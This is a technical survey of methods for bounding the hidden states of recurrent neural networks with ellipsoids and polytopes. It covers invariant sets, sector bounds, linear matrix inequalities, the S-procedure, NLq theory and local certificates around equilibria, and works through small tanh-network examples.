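# Ellipsoidal and polytopic bounds on the hidden states of recurrent neural networks

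## Hidden states, invariant sets and proofs by induction

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers use such networks for speech and translation, and also to model or control physical plants, where a network may run for as long as the plant does. Past inputs affect future outputs only through the hidden state, so a guarantee that holds for unlimited time depends on which hidden states can occur.

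The exact set of hidden states that a recurrent network can reach is usually too complicated to write down. Researchers therefore enclose it in a simpler shape, most often an ellipsoid (a stretched and rotated ball) or a polytope (a bounded region with flat faces). If one step of the network maps every point of the shape back into the shape for every allowed input, then a hidden state that starts inside the shape stays inside it at every later step.

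### The network equation

Let x be the hidden state, a vector of n numbers, let u be the input, and let x⁺ be the hidden state one step later. The networks in question have the form

x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Dφ(v),  v = Cx + Eu.

The matrices A, B, C, D and E contain fixed, trained weights. The vector v, called the pre-activation, is the weighted sum that enters the activation function φ, which acts on each entry of v separately. Common choices of φ are tanh, which maps the real line into the interval from −1 to 1, and the rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(0, v). Only φ is nonlinear, so a proof can keep the linear part unchanged and replace φ with a few inequalities that it satisfies. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, and *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*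 (Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues, 2025) adds a bounded disturbance to it.

The plain tanh network, x⁺ = tanh(Wx + Ru + b), is the special case in which A and B are zero, D is the identity matrix and C is W. To include the bias b, we append a constant 1 to the input vector and let E be the matrix R with b as an extra column. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, use the same method to rewrite a one-layer network that predicts the next output from a window of past inputs and outputs. They also rewrite echo state networks, whose recurrent weights are random and untrained, by storing the previous input as part of the state. Gated architectures such as LSTM and GRU are harder to write in this form. Their equations, which Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2021) set out in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, multiply one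 nonlinear function of the state by another, and the form above does not include such products.

### Reachable sets, invariant sets and induction

Suppose every input comes from a bounded set. The reachable set consists of every hidden state the network can reach from an allowed initial state, in any number of steps, with inputs from that bounded set.

One way to study a recurrent network's hidden states is to unroll the network by copying it k times and feeding each copy's hidden state into the next, then analyse the result as a feedforward network. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, point out that unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)·n neurons, while the worst-case time to verify a feedforward network grows exponentially with its size. A more basic limitation is that analysing k copies proves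 nothing about step k + 1, however fast the computer. Their toy example has a single ReLU neuron that adds each input to its stored value, x⁺ = max(0, x + u), starting from 0 with inputs between −3 and 3. After t steps the state is at most 3t, so five copies are enough to prove that it stays below 16 for five steps, but a constant input of 3 takes it to 18 on the sixth.

A set of hidden states is invariant if, for every state x in it and every allowed input u, the next state x⁺ is also in it. This condition involves only one step, but by induction it implies that if the initial state is in the set, every later state is too. The reachable set is the smallest invariant set that contains the initial states, so any other invariant set containing them is an outer bound on it.

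Computer scientists use the same argument to reason about loops in programs. Jacoby and colleagues define an inductive invariant as a property that provably holds in the initial state and that every step preserves. To prove safety, one lists the bad states and finds an inductive invariant that none of them satisfies.

A property can hold at all times and still fail to be inductive. Take two neurons without input, x₁⁺ = tanh(x₂) and x₂⁺ = tanh(0.5x₁), both starting at 0. The property |x₁| ≤ 0.5 always holds, because the state stays at 0. But the state (0.5, 1) also satisfies it, and one step later x₁ is tanh(1), about 0.76, so induction on this property alone fails. The stronger property that |x₁| and |x₂| are both at most 0.5 is inductive, because tanh(0.5) is about 0.46 and tanh(0.25) is smaller still. Most of the work in this subject consists of finding such a stronger property, that is,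 a set that excludes the bad states and that the dynamics map into itself. Finding one automatically is undecidable in general, as Jacoby and colleagues note, so the usual remedy is to search only among sets of a form chosen in advance, such as ellipsoids, boxes or polytopes with a fixed number of faces. Verification tools for neural networks can also carry out the search.

### Equilibria, basins and Lyapunov functions

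A hidden state x̄ is an equilibrium for the constant input ū if the network maps x̄ to itself, that is, if x̄ = Ax̄ + Bū + Dφ(Cx̄ + Eū). The basin of attraction of x̄ is the set of initial states from which the network converges to x̄ under this input.

The one-neuron network x⁺ = tanh(2x) has three equilibria, at 0 and at about ±0.957. Positive initial states converge to the upper equilibrium, negative ones converge to the lower, and only the initial state 0 leads to 0. The network can therefore store one bit as the sign of its state, and an invariant set can show that bounded noise doesn't flip it. With an input u of size at most 0.1, the network becomes x⁺ = tanh(2x + u). From x = 0.5, the worst input gives tanh(0.9), about 0.72, and a larger x gives a larger value. The interval from 0.5 to 1 is therefore invariant, so a state that starts there never changes sign.

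The standard tool for proving convergence is a Lyapunov function, a positive function V of the state that decreases along trajectories. Blanchini and Miani (2008), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, describe Lyapunov functions as energy-type functions and stress that their sublevel sets, the regions where V is below some constant, are invariant. Because V decreases, a state with V(x) ≤ c cannot move to one where V exceeds c. For example, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function for x⁺ = tanh(0.5x), since |tanh(v)| ≤ |v| and each step therefore reduces V to at most a quarter of its value.

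A persistent input keeps pushing the state off its equilibrium, so V can no longer decrease everywhere. A weaker condition is enough to make the set where V(x) ≤ 1 invariant, namely that no allowed input takes a state in the set out of it. Control theorists also use input-to-state stability, which requires the influence of the initial state to fade and the remaining deviation to stay within a bound set by the size of the input. Bonassi and colleagues observe that this property implies bounded states for bounded inputs. Requiring it to hold from every initial state is demanding. A network with several attracting equilibria has no Lyapunov function that decreases everywhere towards one of them, so a proof about such a network has to be local, valid only inside a stated region.

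### The free box of tanh networks

For a plain tanh network, the box [−1, 1]ⁿ is an invariant set that takes no computation to find. Every entry of tanh(Wx + Ru + b) lies between −1 and 1, so the hidden state is in the box after one step, wherever it started, and stays there. This holds even if the inputs are unbounded.

The box is the same for every plain tanh network with n neurons, whatever the weights or the size of the inputs, so it can prove only what is true of all such networks. For example, if x⁺ = tanh(0.5x + u) starts from 0 with |u| ≤ 0.1, then |x| can approach but not exceed r ≈ 0.195, the solution of r = tanh(0.5r + 0.1). The network therefore meets a safety requirement that |x| stay below 0.5, but the box cannot prove this. These errors add up across neurons. If an output sums 100 such neurons, each with weight 0.1, the box gives bounds of ±10, while the tighter bound on each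 neuron gives ±1.95. The box also contains every equilibrium, so it cannot separate the two states of the one-bit memory above.

Even this weak bound depends on there being no linear term. With x⁺ = 0.9x + tanh(v), the state can leave [−1, 1], but [−10, 10] is invariant because 0.9·10 + 1 = 10. If the factor 0.9 becomes 1, the state can grow without limit. *A Basic Recurrent Neural Network Model* (2016) proves the corresponding result for vectors, that when all eigenvalues of the constant matrix A have modulus below one, bounded inputs keep trajectories in a bounded region or bring them to it. The proof finds an ellipsoid outside which a Lyapunov function must decrease.

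The ReLU activation does not by itself confine the hidden state to a bounded box, since max(0, v) has no upper limit. The accumulating neuron of Jacoby and colleagues has no bounded invariant set containing its starting point, because a constant input of 3 drives it past every bound. Halving its recurrent weight gives x⁺ = max(0, 0.5x + u), and the interval [0, 6] is then invariant for the same inputs. Whether a ReLU network has a bounded invariant set therefore depends on its weights, and the set has to be computed.

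### Ellipsoids and polytopes

An ellipsoid centred at the origin is the set E(S) of all x with xᵀS⁻¹x ≤ 1, where S is a positive definite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix with zᵀSz > 0 for every nonzero z. The axes of the ellipsoid lie along the eigenvectors of S, and their half-lengths are the square roots of the corresponding eigenvalues. In one dimension, E(S) is the interval |x| ≤ √S. In any dimension, E(S) is a sublevel set of the quadratic function V(x) = xᵀS⁻¹x, so ellipsoids and quadratic Lyapunov functions appear together in the literature. A shifted ellipsoid is centred at a nonzero equilibrium x̄, and its definition uses x − x̄ in place of x.

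An ellipsoid takes little storage. Its symmetric n × n matrix has n(n + 1)/2 free entries, about n²/2, so an ellipsoid for 100 neurons takes 5,050 numbers, plus 100 more if its centre is not at the origin. This count stays the same however complicated the reachable set is. The family of shapes is also fixed, since every ellipsoid is symmetric about its centre and has no corners.

A polytope, such as a box, is a bounded set described by finitely many linear inequalities, one for each face. In n dimensions each inequality takes n + 1 numbers. There is no limit on the number of inequalities, and with enough of them a polytope can approximate any bounded convex set as closely as one likes. Houska, Müller and Villanueva (2024), in *Polyhedral Control Design*, warn that the number needed generally grows exponentially with the dimension. The size of the description also depends on whether it lists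 faces or corners. A cube has 2n faces and 2ⁿ corners, so for 100 neurons a list of faces has 200 entries, while a list of corners would have about 10³⁰. The set of points whose coordinates have absolute values summing to at most 1 has 2n corners and 2ⁿ faces. Algorithms that must convert between the two formats can therefore fail even at small n. Houska and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about polytopes in high dimension, because methods that rely on linear programming can handle thousands or even millions of faces and corners.

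According to *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017), the common compromise is to fix the complexity of the set beforehand, using ellipsoids or polytopes of limited size, and accept a conservative answer to keep the computation practical. A conservative method may compute a valid set that is larger than necessary, or find no set although one exists.

### Sector bounds

To check invariance over a whole ellipsoid, a proof needs facts about φ that hold for infinitely many pre-activations at once. A sector bound is the usual one. Draw the graph of tanh, then draw two straight lines through the origin, the horizontal axis and the diagonal with slope 1. To the right of the origin the curve lies above the axis and below the diagonal, and to the left the order is reversed. The graph stays inside the double wedge, or sector, between the two lines. A single inequality expresses this:

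φ(v)·(v − φ(v)) ≥ 0 for every v.

Both factors are positive on the right and negative on the left. La Bella and colleagues prove the inequality for every increasing activation function that passes through the origin with slope 1, never changes faster than its argument, and takes values between −1 and 1. For a layer of neurons, one multiplies each neuron's inequality by any positive number and adds the results.

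The wedge also contains the zero function and φ(v) = v, so a proof that uses only the sector bound has to hold for both. Take x⁺ = 1.5x − tanh(x), where the linear part increases the size of the state and the activation reduces it. If φ = 0 replaces tanh, the state grows by half at every step, so this sector bound alone cannot prove that the state stays bounded. A local sector bound can give a proof on a smaller set. As long as |v| ≤ 1, the ratio tanh(v)/v is at least tanh(1), about 0.76, so the slope of the wedge's lower line can be raised from 0 to 0.76. The next state is then at most 0.74 times the current one in size, so [−1, 1] is invariant and every trajectory that starts in it converges to 0. No proof can cover all states, because those larger than about 1.92 in size diverge. A narrower wedge is valid on a shorter interval, and the proof has to show that the pre-activation never leaves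 that interval. Ravasio and colleagues make this trade-off explicit with one adjustable number per neuron, in a version of the bound that compares two pre-activations.

### Matrix inequalities and the S-procedure

The remaining tools turn the condition that an ellipsoid is invariant into a problem a computer can solve. The standard reference is Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*.

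A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z. A linear matrix inequality (LMI) requires a symmetric matrix to be positive semidefinite, where each entry is a linear function of some unknowns plus a constant. For example, the matrix with rows (1, t) and (t, 1) is positive semidefinite exactly when −1 ≤ t ≤ 1. The solutions of an LMI form a convex set. A semidefinite program minimises or maximises a linear function of the unknowns over such a set. In the example, maximising t gives 1. If all the matrices are diagonal, the problem reduces to linear programming. Algorithms solve semidefinite programs in polynomial time, and Boyd and colleagues regard a control problem as solved once they have reduced it to this form.

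Many conditions on ellipsoids contain the inverse of the unknown matrix S, so they are not linear in S as written. The Schur complement removes the inverse. In the scalar case, the matrix with rows (q, m) and (m, r) is positive definite exactly when r > 0 and q − m²/r > 0. The matrix contains neither the square nor the division in the second condition. The same equivalence holds for matrix blocks, with rows (q, m) and (mᵀ, r) and with m r⁻¹ mᵀ in place of m²/r. Setting q = 1, m = xᵀ and r = S shows that a point x lies strictly inside E(S), meaning xᵀS⁻¹x < 1, exactly when the matrix with rows (1, xᵀ) and (x, S) is positive definite, which is an LMI in S.

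The S-procedure gives a sufficient condition for one quadratic inequality to hold whenever several others do. Invariance has this form, since the next state must be in the ellipsoid whenever the current state is in the ellipsoid, the input is allowed and the sector bound holds. If the desired inequality is F₀ ≥ 0 and the assumptions are F₁ ≥ 0, F₂ ≥ 0 and so on, it is enough to find nonnegative multipliers τ₁, τ₂, … such that F₀ − τ₁F₁ − τ₂F₂ − … is nonnegative for all values of the variables. This is equivalent to a certain matrix being positive semidefinite, so it is an LMI in the multipliers.

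The network x⁺ = tanh(0.5x + u) with |u| ≤ 0.1 is small enough to show the whole argument. The claim is that the interval |x| ≤ 0.2 is invariant. With v = 0.5x + u and φ = tanh(v), the following identity holds for all x and u:

0.04 − φ² = 0.5·(0.04 − x²) + 2·(0.01 − u²) + 2·φ(v − φ) + (0.5x − u)² + (v − φ)².

The first term on the right is nonnegative because x is in the interval, the second because u is an allowed input, the third by the sector bound, and the last two because they are squares. Hence φ², the square of the next state, is at most 0.04, and the interval is invariant. The multipliers are 0.5, 2 and 2. In n dimensions, a solver searches for the multipliers, and positive semidefinite matrices replace the two squares. The combination of LMIs and the S-procedure is older than the solvers. Boyd and colleagues credit the control theorist V. Yakubovich with first using it systematically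 to prove that nonlinear control systems are stable, in papers that began in 1962.

With a single assumption that some point satisfies strictly, the S-procedure has a suitable multiplier whenever the claim is true. With several assumptions, the S-procedure is only sufficient, and suitable multipliers may not exist even when the claim is true. In this example the multipliers are the best possible, but the interval's bound of 0.2 is still slightly larger than the true limit of 0.195. The gap comes from the sector bound, which φ(v) = v also satisfies. For that function, a constant input of 0.1 drives the state towards 0.2, so no proof that uses only this sector bound can establish a smaller interval.

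## The 1990s: ellipsoids from semidefinite programs and global sector bounds

Boyd and colleagues trace the history of matrix inequalities from about 1890, when Lyapunov's method first produced them. For most of the following century, engineers could solve them only in special cases. In the 1940s, Lur'e, Postnikov and others in the Soviet Union applied Lyapunov's method to control loops with a nonlinear actuator. They checked the resulting conditions by hand, so they could treat only systems with two or three state variables. In the early 1960s, Yakubovich, Popov and Kalman reduced the conditions to graphical tests. These worked for larger systems but were of little use for those with more than one nonlinearity, such as recurrent networks, which have one per neuron.

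Numerical optimisation removed that limit. In the early 1980s Pyatnitskii and Skorodinskii wrote Lur'e's problem, extended to several nonlinearities, as a convex optimisation problem with linear matrix inequalities (LMIs) and solved it by computer. In 1988 Nesterov and Nemirovskii developed interior-point methods for such problems, and these methods proved fast in practice. Researchers could then search for an ellipsoid and one multiplier per neuron at the same time.

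### Reachable states under peak-bounded inputs

Boyd and colleagues bound reachable states when the input has either limited energy (the integral of its squared size over all time) or a limited peak (its largest size at any moment). Under the energy limit, the best ellipsoid for a linear system is exactly the reachable set if the inputs can influence every direction of the state space. A network that runs indefinitely needs the peak limit, because an input that never dies out has infinite energy.

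The book treats continuous-time systems such as dx/dt = Ax + Bw with inputs bounded by ‖w‖ ≤ 1. If V does not increase whenever V(x) ≥ 1, a trajectory that starts at 0 stays in the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1, because leaving it would require V to increase past 1. The S-procedure replaces the condition on V with the inequality dV/dt ≤ −α(V − ‖w‖²) for some α ≥ 0. For any fixed α, this is an LMI in the ellipsoid's matrix, but it is not an LMI in both unknowns because they are multiplied together. Boyd and colleagues credit F. Schweppe with related work from 1973, in which the ellipsoid changes over time and its matrix follows a differential equation with very similar terms.

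The book handles nonlinear systems by replacing each nonlinearity with an uncertain gain. In one version, every component pᵢ of the nonlinear term satisfies |pᵢ| ≤ |qᵢ|, where qᵢ is the signal entering it, and the S-procedure uses a separate multiplier for each component. This version suits neural networks, whose activation functions act on each entry separately. But for peak-bounded inputs, Boyd and colleagues write out only the version with a single bound on the whole vector and leave the componentwise extension to the reader.

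### Recurrent networks as uncertain linear systems

*Nonlinear system identification using neural state space models* (Suykens, De Moor and Vandewalle, 1994) links these methods to recurrent networks by writing tanh(v) as γv, where the gain γ is tanh(v)/v, or 1 if v = 0. The gain is above 0 and at most 1. A network x⁺ = tanh(Wx) becomes x⁺ = ΓWx, where Γ is a diagonal matrix that holds the neurons' gains and changes from step to step. Setting γ = 0.5 + 0.5δ, with |δ| ≤ 1, splits this into a fixed linear system and a bounded disturbance of it. The condition |δ| ≤ 1 is the sector bound in another form. The aim was to make trained networks usable in robust control, which designs controllers for linear models with bounded errors.

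Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor developed the idea into NLq theory. An NLq system passes its state through q layers at every step, each consisting of a matrix followed by functions that satisfy a sector condition. In *Global asymptotic stability criteria for multilayer recurrent neural networks*, Suykens and Vandewalle (1995) derived sufficient conditions for networks of this form to be stable, with and without external inputs. In *NLq Theory*, Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor (1996) applied the same framework to loops in which one network models the plant and another controls it.

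The simplest NLq test is diagonal scaling. For x⁺ = ΓWx, look for a positive diagonal matrix T such that TWT⁻¹ shortens every vector. Then ‖Tx‖ decreases at every step:

‖TΓWx‖ = ‖ΓTWx‖ ≤ ‖TWx‖ = ‖TWT⁻¹(Tx)‖ < ‖Tx‖.

The first equality holds because diagonal matrices commute, and the inequality after it holds because no gain exceeds 1. The level sets of ‖Tx‖ are ellipsoids whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. Replacing T with a matrix that has off-diagonal entries would allow tilted ellipsoids, but such a matrix does not commute with Γ. Changing the order can then increase the norm by a factor of up to the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretching factor to its smallest. *NLq theory* (Suykens, Vandewalle and De Moor, 1997) lists criteria based on diagonal scaling, diagonal dominance and condition numbers.

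The 1997 paper also uses the test during training, as a constraint when fitting a network to measured data. In its example, the data come from a stable system disturbed by noise. Ordinary training can produce a network that, unlike the system, oscillates forever in a limit cycle, and the constraint prevents this.

For networks with inputs, NLq theory bounds the output's energy relative to the input's. To bound the hidden state itself when the input's peak is limited, one can combine the sector inequality from NLq theory with the α-weighted condition from Boyd and colleagues.

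### Deriving the certificate

Let V(x) = xᵀS⁻¹x, so that E(S) is the set where V(x) ≤ 1, and let every input satisfy ‖u‖ ≤ ū. The certificate requires, for some α between 0 and 1,

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − α)V(x) + α‖u‖²/ū².

For a state in E(S) and an allowed input, the right-hand side is a weighted average of two numbers that are at most 1, so V(x⁺) ≤ 1 and E(S) is invariant. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives V(x⁺) − 1 ≤ (1 − α)(V(x) − 1) for every allowed input. Outside E(S), the amount by which V exceeds 1 is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − α at each step, so every trajectory enters E(S) or approaches it.

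The weights 1 − α and α are S-procedure multipliers for the assumptions V(x) ≤ 1 and ‖u‖² ≤ ū². The S-procedure requires only that their sum be at most 1. If the sum is less than 1, raising the input's multiplier until the sum equals 1 makes the remaining inequality easier to satisfy, so fixing the sum at 1 loses no generality. Boyd and colleagues use the same argument in continuous time to reduce two multipliers to one.

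The activation function enters through its sector bound. With M a diagonal matrix of positive multipliers, one per neuron, and φ short for the vector φ(v), the sector inequalities add up to

2φᵀM(v − φ) ≥ 0.

By the S-procedure, it is enough that

(1 − α)V(x) + α‖u‖²/ū² − V(x⁺) − 2φᵀM(v − φ) ≥ 0

for all vectors x, u and φ, with φ now treated as a free variable instead of a function of v.

Substituting x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Dφ and v = Cx + Eu turns the left-hand side into a quadratic function of x, u and φ. With P = S⁻¹ and F = [A B D], it is nonnegative everywhere exactly when the matrix G − FᵀPF is positive semidefinite, where G has the block rows

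```
( (1−α)P      0         −CᵀM )
(   0      (α/ū²)I      −EᵀM )
(  −MC       −ME         2M  )
```

For fixed α this is already an LMI in P and M. A form in S is more convenient for some purposes, and the Schur complement supplies it. The term FᵀPF moves into an extra row and column, with S in the corner. Multiplying the first block row and column by S, and the third by U = M⁻¹, then removes the remaining inverses. The condition becomes that the matrix

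```
( (1−α)S      0        −SCᵀ      SAᵀ )
(   0      (α/ū²)I      −Eᵀ       Bᵀ )
(  −CS       −E         2U       UDᵀ )
(   AS        B         DU        S  )
```

is positive semidefinite. The unknowns are the symmetric matrix S and the diagonal matrix U, and every block is linear in them once α has a value. For a plain tanh network with 100 neurons and 10 inputs, the matrix has 310 rows and there are 5,150 unknowns. The signs of the multipliers need no separate constraint, since a positive semidefinite matrix has no negative diagonal entries. The lecture notes Stanford's *Analysis of systems with sector nonlinearities* make the same observation about a continuous-time version.

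For a plain network without inputs, diagonal scaling is the special case in which S is diagonal and U = S. The larger LMI allows a tilted ellipsoid while keeping the multipliers diagonal, so it needs no condition-number factor.

### Searching over α

The role of α is easiest to see without an activation function. For x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the certificate reduces to

S ⪰ ASAᵀ/(1 − α) + (ū²/α)BBᵀ,

where ⪰ means that the left side minus the right side is positive semidefinite. The first term on the right accounts for the current state and the second for the new input. A small α inflates the input term, and an α near 1 inflates the state term. The best value depends on how quickly the network forgets, so it has to come from a search.

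If ρ is the largest modulus of any eigenvalue of A or of A + DC, no α above 1 − ρ² can work, because even without inputs the state may shrink by no more than a factor ρ per step. One can try, say, 30 values between 0 and 1 − ρ², solve a semidefinite program for each, keep the best ellipsoid and refine the grid around it. Any α for which the program has a solution gives a valid invariant set, so a coarse grid only makes the bound less tight. For a purely linear system, the smallest possible trace of S is a convex function of α, so any local minimum is also the global minimum.

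Discrete-time tests commonly split the bound on the next state between the current state and the disturbance. Griffioen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Invariant Sets for Gaussian Process State Space Models*, measure length by the square root of V and apply the triangle inequality. One condition limits the linear part of a step to √η times the current length, and another limits the disturbances to the remaining 1 − √η. Both conditions are linear in S once η is fixed, so η takes the place of 1 − α.

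### Choosing what to minimise

Many ellipsoids satisfy the matrix inequality, and the objective of the semidefinite program selects one. The volume of E(S) is proportional to the square root of det S, so minimising log det S gives the smallest volume. Because log det S is not convex in S, Boyd and colleagues take P = S⁻¹ as the unknown and minimise log det P⁻¹, which is convex in P, subject to the first of the two matrix inequalities above.

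An ellipsoid with a small volume can still be long. An ellipse with half-lengths 10 and 0.01 has a tenth of the area of the unit circle but reaches ten times as far. If the inputs to a linear system cannot influence some direction, the reachable set is flat, its volume is zero, and the minimisation has no lower limit. The trace of S, the sum of the squared half-lengths, penalises long axes and is linear in S. Boyd and colleagues also obtain the smallest diameter by minimising the largest eigenvalue of S, which is the square of the longest half-length.

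A safety requirement usually concerns particular directions. The largest value of aᵀx over E(S) is √(aᵀSa), so minimising aᵀSa, again a linear function of S, makes the ellipsoid as narrow as possible in the direction a. If the minimum is below c², the network can never reach a state with aᵀx ≥ c from inside the ellipsoid. Boyd and colleagues point out that when the safe region is a polytope, each face can have its own ellipsoid. Each ellipsoid contains the reachable set, so their intersection does too. A polytope with 20 faces then requires 20 searches over α, but the intersection can be much tighter than a single ellipsoid that has to fit within all the faces.

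### A neuron with weight 0.5

The network x⁺ = tanh(0.5x + u) with |u| ≤ 0.2 is small enough to solve by hand. Its ellipsoid is an interval |x| ≤ r, with S = r². Since |tanh(v)| ≤ |v|, it is enough that

(0.5x + u)²/r² ≤ (1 − α)x²/r² + αu²/0.04

for all x and u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this holds exactly when

0.25/(1 − α) + 0.04/(αr²) ≤ 1.

The first term is the squared weight divided by 1 − α, so α must be below 0.75. Solving for the smallest interval gives r² = 0.04(1 − α)/(α(0.75 − α)). The certified bound r is about 0.74 at α = 0.1, 0.49 at α = 0.25, and 0.59 at α = 0.7. The smallest bound is at α = 0.5, where r² = 0.16 and therefore |x| ≤ 0.4.

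Under a constant input of 0.2, the state approaches the solution of r = tanh(0.5r + 0.2), about 0.365. This is the true limit, so the certified interval is about 10 per cent too wide. As in the earlier case of |u| ≤ 0.1, the difference arises because the sector also contains φ(v) = v, for which the true limit is 0.4. The shape and α do not contribute, since an interval is the right shape in one dimension and α has its best value. Raising the sector's lower line would not help, because the upper line causes the gap. The upper line cannot be lowered, since tanh is tangent to it at the origin.

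The error grows with the input. The input bound ū enters the formula for r² only as a factor, so α = 0.5 remains the best choice and the certified bound is always 2ū.

| Input bound ū | Certified bound on the state | True limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.195 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.365 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.688 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.895 |

At ū = 0.5 the certificate gives a bound no tighter than the free box [−1, 1], and for larger inputs the bound is looser. Small inputs keep tanh in its nearly linear range, where the diagonal approximates it well, but the sector bound does not account for the saturation that larger inputs cause.

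A constant bias has a similar effect. If the 0.2 is a bias and there is no other input, the network is x⁺ = tanh(0.5x + 0.2), and every trajectory converges to about 0.365. If the bias is treated as an input of size at most 0.2, the certificate still gives the whole interval from −0.4 to 0.4, because it also allows for a bias that changes sign at every step. Almost every trained network has nonzero biases, but Nguyen (2012) notes in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Dissipativity* that the NLq criteria did not cover them.

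### The cost of a global sector

A certificate based on the global sector has to hold for every activation function in that sector. For a pre-activation of 3, tanh gives 0.995, but the sector allows any value from 0 to 3, so the proof has to cover an output about three times the real one. For small pre-activations, tanh is almost the identity, but the proof still has to cover an output of zero. It also has to cover gains (ratios of output to pre-activation) that vary from step to step and from neuron to neuron.

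In their 1994 paper, Suykens and colleagues fitted a network with three hidden states and seven tanh units in its state update to data from a simulated system with hysteresis. On the training data, the gains of five of the seven units never fell below 0.73, although the full interval runs from 0 to 1. Using the observed ranges instead would give a much tighter description, but Suykens and colleagues call this heuristic because other inputs may take the gains outside those ranges.

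Because the sector includes φ = 0, sometimes no certificate exists. Take x⁺ = x − 0.5·tanh(x) + u with |u| ≤ 0.2, an accumulator that its activation function pulls back towards zero. From 0 the state never exceeds about 0.424, the point where 0.5·tanh(x) equals 0.2. But the certificate must also cover φ = 0, for which the network becomes x⁺ = x + u and can grow without limit, so the matrix inequality has no solution. La Bella and colleagues use the LMI without inputs as a baseline for their own local method. They prove that this LMI has a solution only if A and A + DC, the linear systems for φ = 0 and φ(v) = v, are both stable and share one quadratic Lyapunov function. Control loops often include an integrator to remove steady errors, and these loops fail the stability requirement. La Bella and colleagues conclude that the global condition is often too conservative for practical use.

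Passing the test at both ends of the sector is still not enough, because the gains of different neurons can vary independently. Consider two neurons without input,

x₁⁺ = tanh(2x₁ − 4x₂),  x₂⁺ = tanh(x₁ − 2x₂).

With φ(v) = v, the state reaches zero after two steps, and with φ = 0 after one. The tanh network also converges to zero from every starting point. Let s = x₁ − 2x₂ and t = tanh(s). One step takes s to tanh(2s) − 2·tanh(s), which equals −2t³/(1 + t²) and is smaller in magnitude than s unless s = 0. But the sector also allows the first neuron to be linear while the second stays at zero. Then x₁⁺ = 2x₁ from the second step on, so no certificate based on separate global sectors can exist for this network, even though it is stable. The sector inequalities omit the fact that both neurons respond to the same quantity s, which prevents the second from staying at zero while the first responds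 strongly.

Some of the conservatism comes from the ellipsoid rather than the sector, and it affects even linear systems. Boyd and colleagues describe a family of systems with n state variables and widely separated time scales. For these systems, the best invariant-ellipsoid bound on the peak output after an impulse is 2n − 1 times the true peak, or 19 times with ten state variables.

Turner, Herrmann and Postlethwaite write that sector-based results are well known to be conservative but are still widely used by control engineers. These results are attractive because one convex program yields a proof for all initial states and all time. That program has no solution for a network with several equilibria, such as the one-bit memory x⁺ = tanh(2x). In *Robust local stability of multilayer recurrent neural networks*, Suykens, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000) instead used a local condition, which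 describes the basin of attraction of the origin with a level set of a quadratic Lyapunov function.

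## From 2000: networks with several equilibria and local bounds around one of them

A network that stores a choice or a memory needs at least two states in which it can rest. Bengio and Frasconi explain why in their 1993 conference paper *Credit Assignment through Time*. The network stores one bit by keeping its hidden state inside or outside some region. Its dynamics can hold the state inside the region if the region is the basin of attraction of an equilibrium. An input erases the bit by pushing the state out, possibly into another basin.

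The number of equilibria a network should have depends on its task. Cheng, Lin and Shih (2006), in *Multistability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, contrast optimisation with associative memory. A network that solves an optimisation problem should have a single equilibrium that attracts every state, so that the answer doesn't depend on the starting point. An associative memory needs many stable equilibria (multistability), one for each stored pattern. Yi, Tan and Lee (2003), in *Multistability Analysis for Recurrent Neural Networks with Unsaturating Piecewise Linear Transfer Functions*, give decision making as another task for which a single stable state can be too restrictive. Multistability may also help training, according to the title of *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021).

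### Why no global certificate can exist

Suppose a network has two different equilibria, x̄ and z, for the same constant input, and some Lyapunov function V proves convergence to x̄ from everywhere. Then V(x⁺) < V(x) for every x other than x̄, where x⁺ is the state after x. At x = z the next state is z again, which gives V(z) < V(z), a contradiction. This holds for any V and any activation function, so neither a more flexible Lyapunov function nor a tighter description of tanh can make such a proof possible. It also holds when z is unstable.

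The α-weighted certificate from the 1990s methods fails in the same way. With zero input, it requires V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − α)V(x). At an equilibrium z, this becomes V(z) ≤ (1 − α)V(z), so V(z) = 0 and z must be the origin. If the network has any other equilibrium under zero input, the semidefinite program has no solution for any α between 0 and 1.

A network with several equilibria can still have a global bound on its states, such as the box that the range of tanh gives for a plain tanh network, but a proof that separates the equilibria has to be restricted to a region around one of them.

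If all eigenvalues of the network linearised at x̄ have modulus below one, then states close enough to x̄ converge to it, but the eigenvalues do not determine how close they must be. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the region in which a linear approximation is valid cannot contain a second isolated equilibrium.

### A neuron with weight 2

The one-bit memory x⁺ = tanh(2x + u) shows how a local proof works. For u = 0, it has equilibria at 0 and ±0.9575. The map has slope 2 at 0, so small deviations from 0 grow. Its slope at ±0.9575 is about 0.17, so small deviations from them shrink.

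Take x̄ = 0.9575, where the pre-activation is 2x̄ = 1.915. Write e = x − x̄ for the deviation of the state and d = 2e + u for the deviation of the pre-activation. Then

e⁺ = tanh(1.915 + d) − tanh(1.915).

The sector bound now has to compare tanh with lines through the point (1.915, 0.9575) instead of the origin. Suppose |e| ≤ 0.3 and |u| ≤ 0.3, so that |d| ≤ 0.9. For positive pre-activations the graph of tanh flattens as it rises, so the steepest line from the equilibrium to another point in this range goes to the far left end, at 1.015. Its slope is

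(0.9575 − 0.7678)/0.9 ≈ 0.211.

The change in tanh is therefore between 0 and 0.211 times d, and the next deviation is at most 0.211·0.9 ≈ 0.19. This is less than 0.3, so the interval from 0.6575 to 1.2575 is invariant and the stored sign doesn't change. The argument isn't circular because the limits on e and u are set first. They keep the pre-activation in the range where the sector bound holds, and the sector bound then keeps the next state in the interval.

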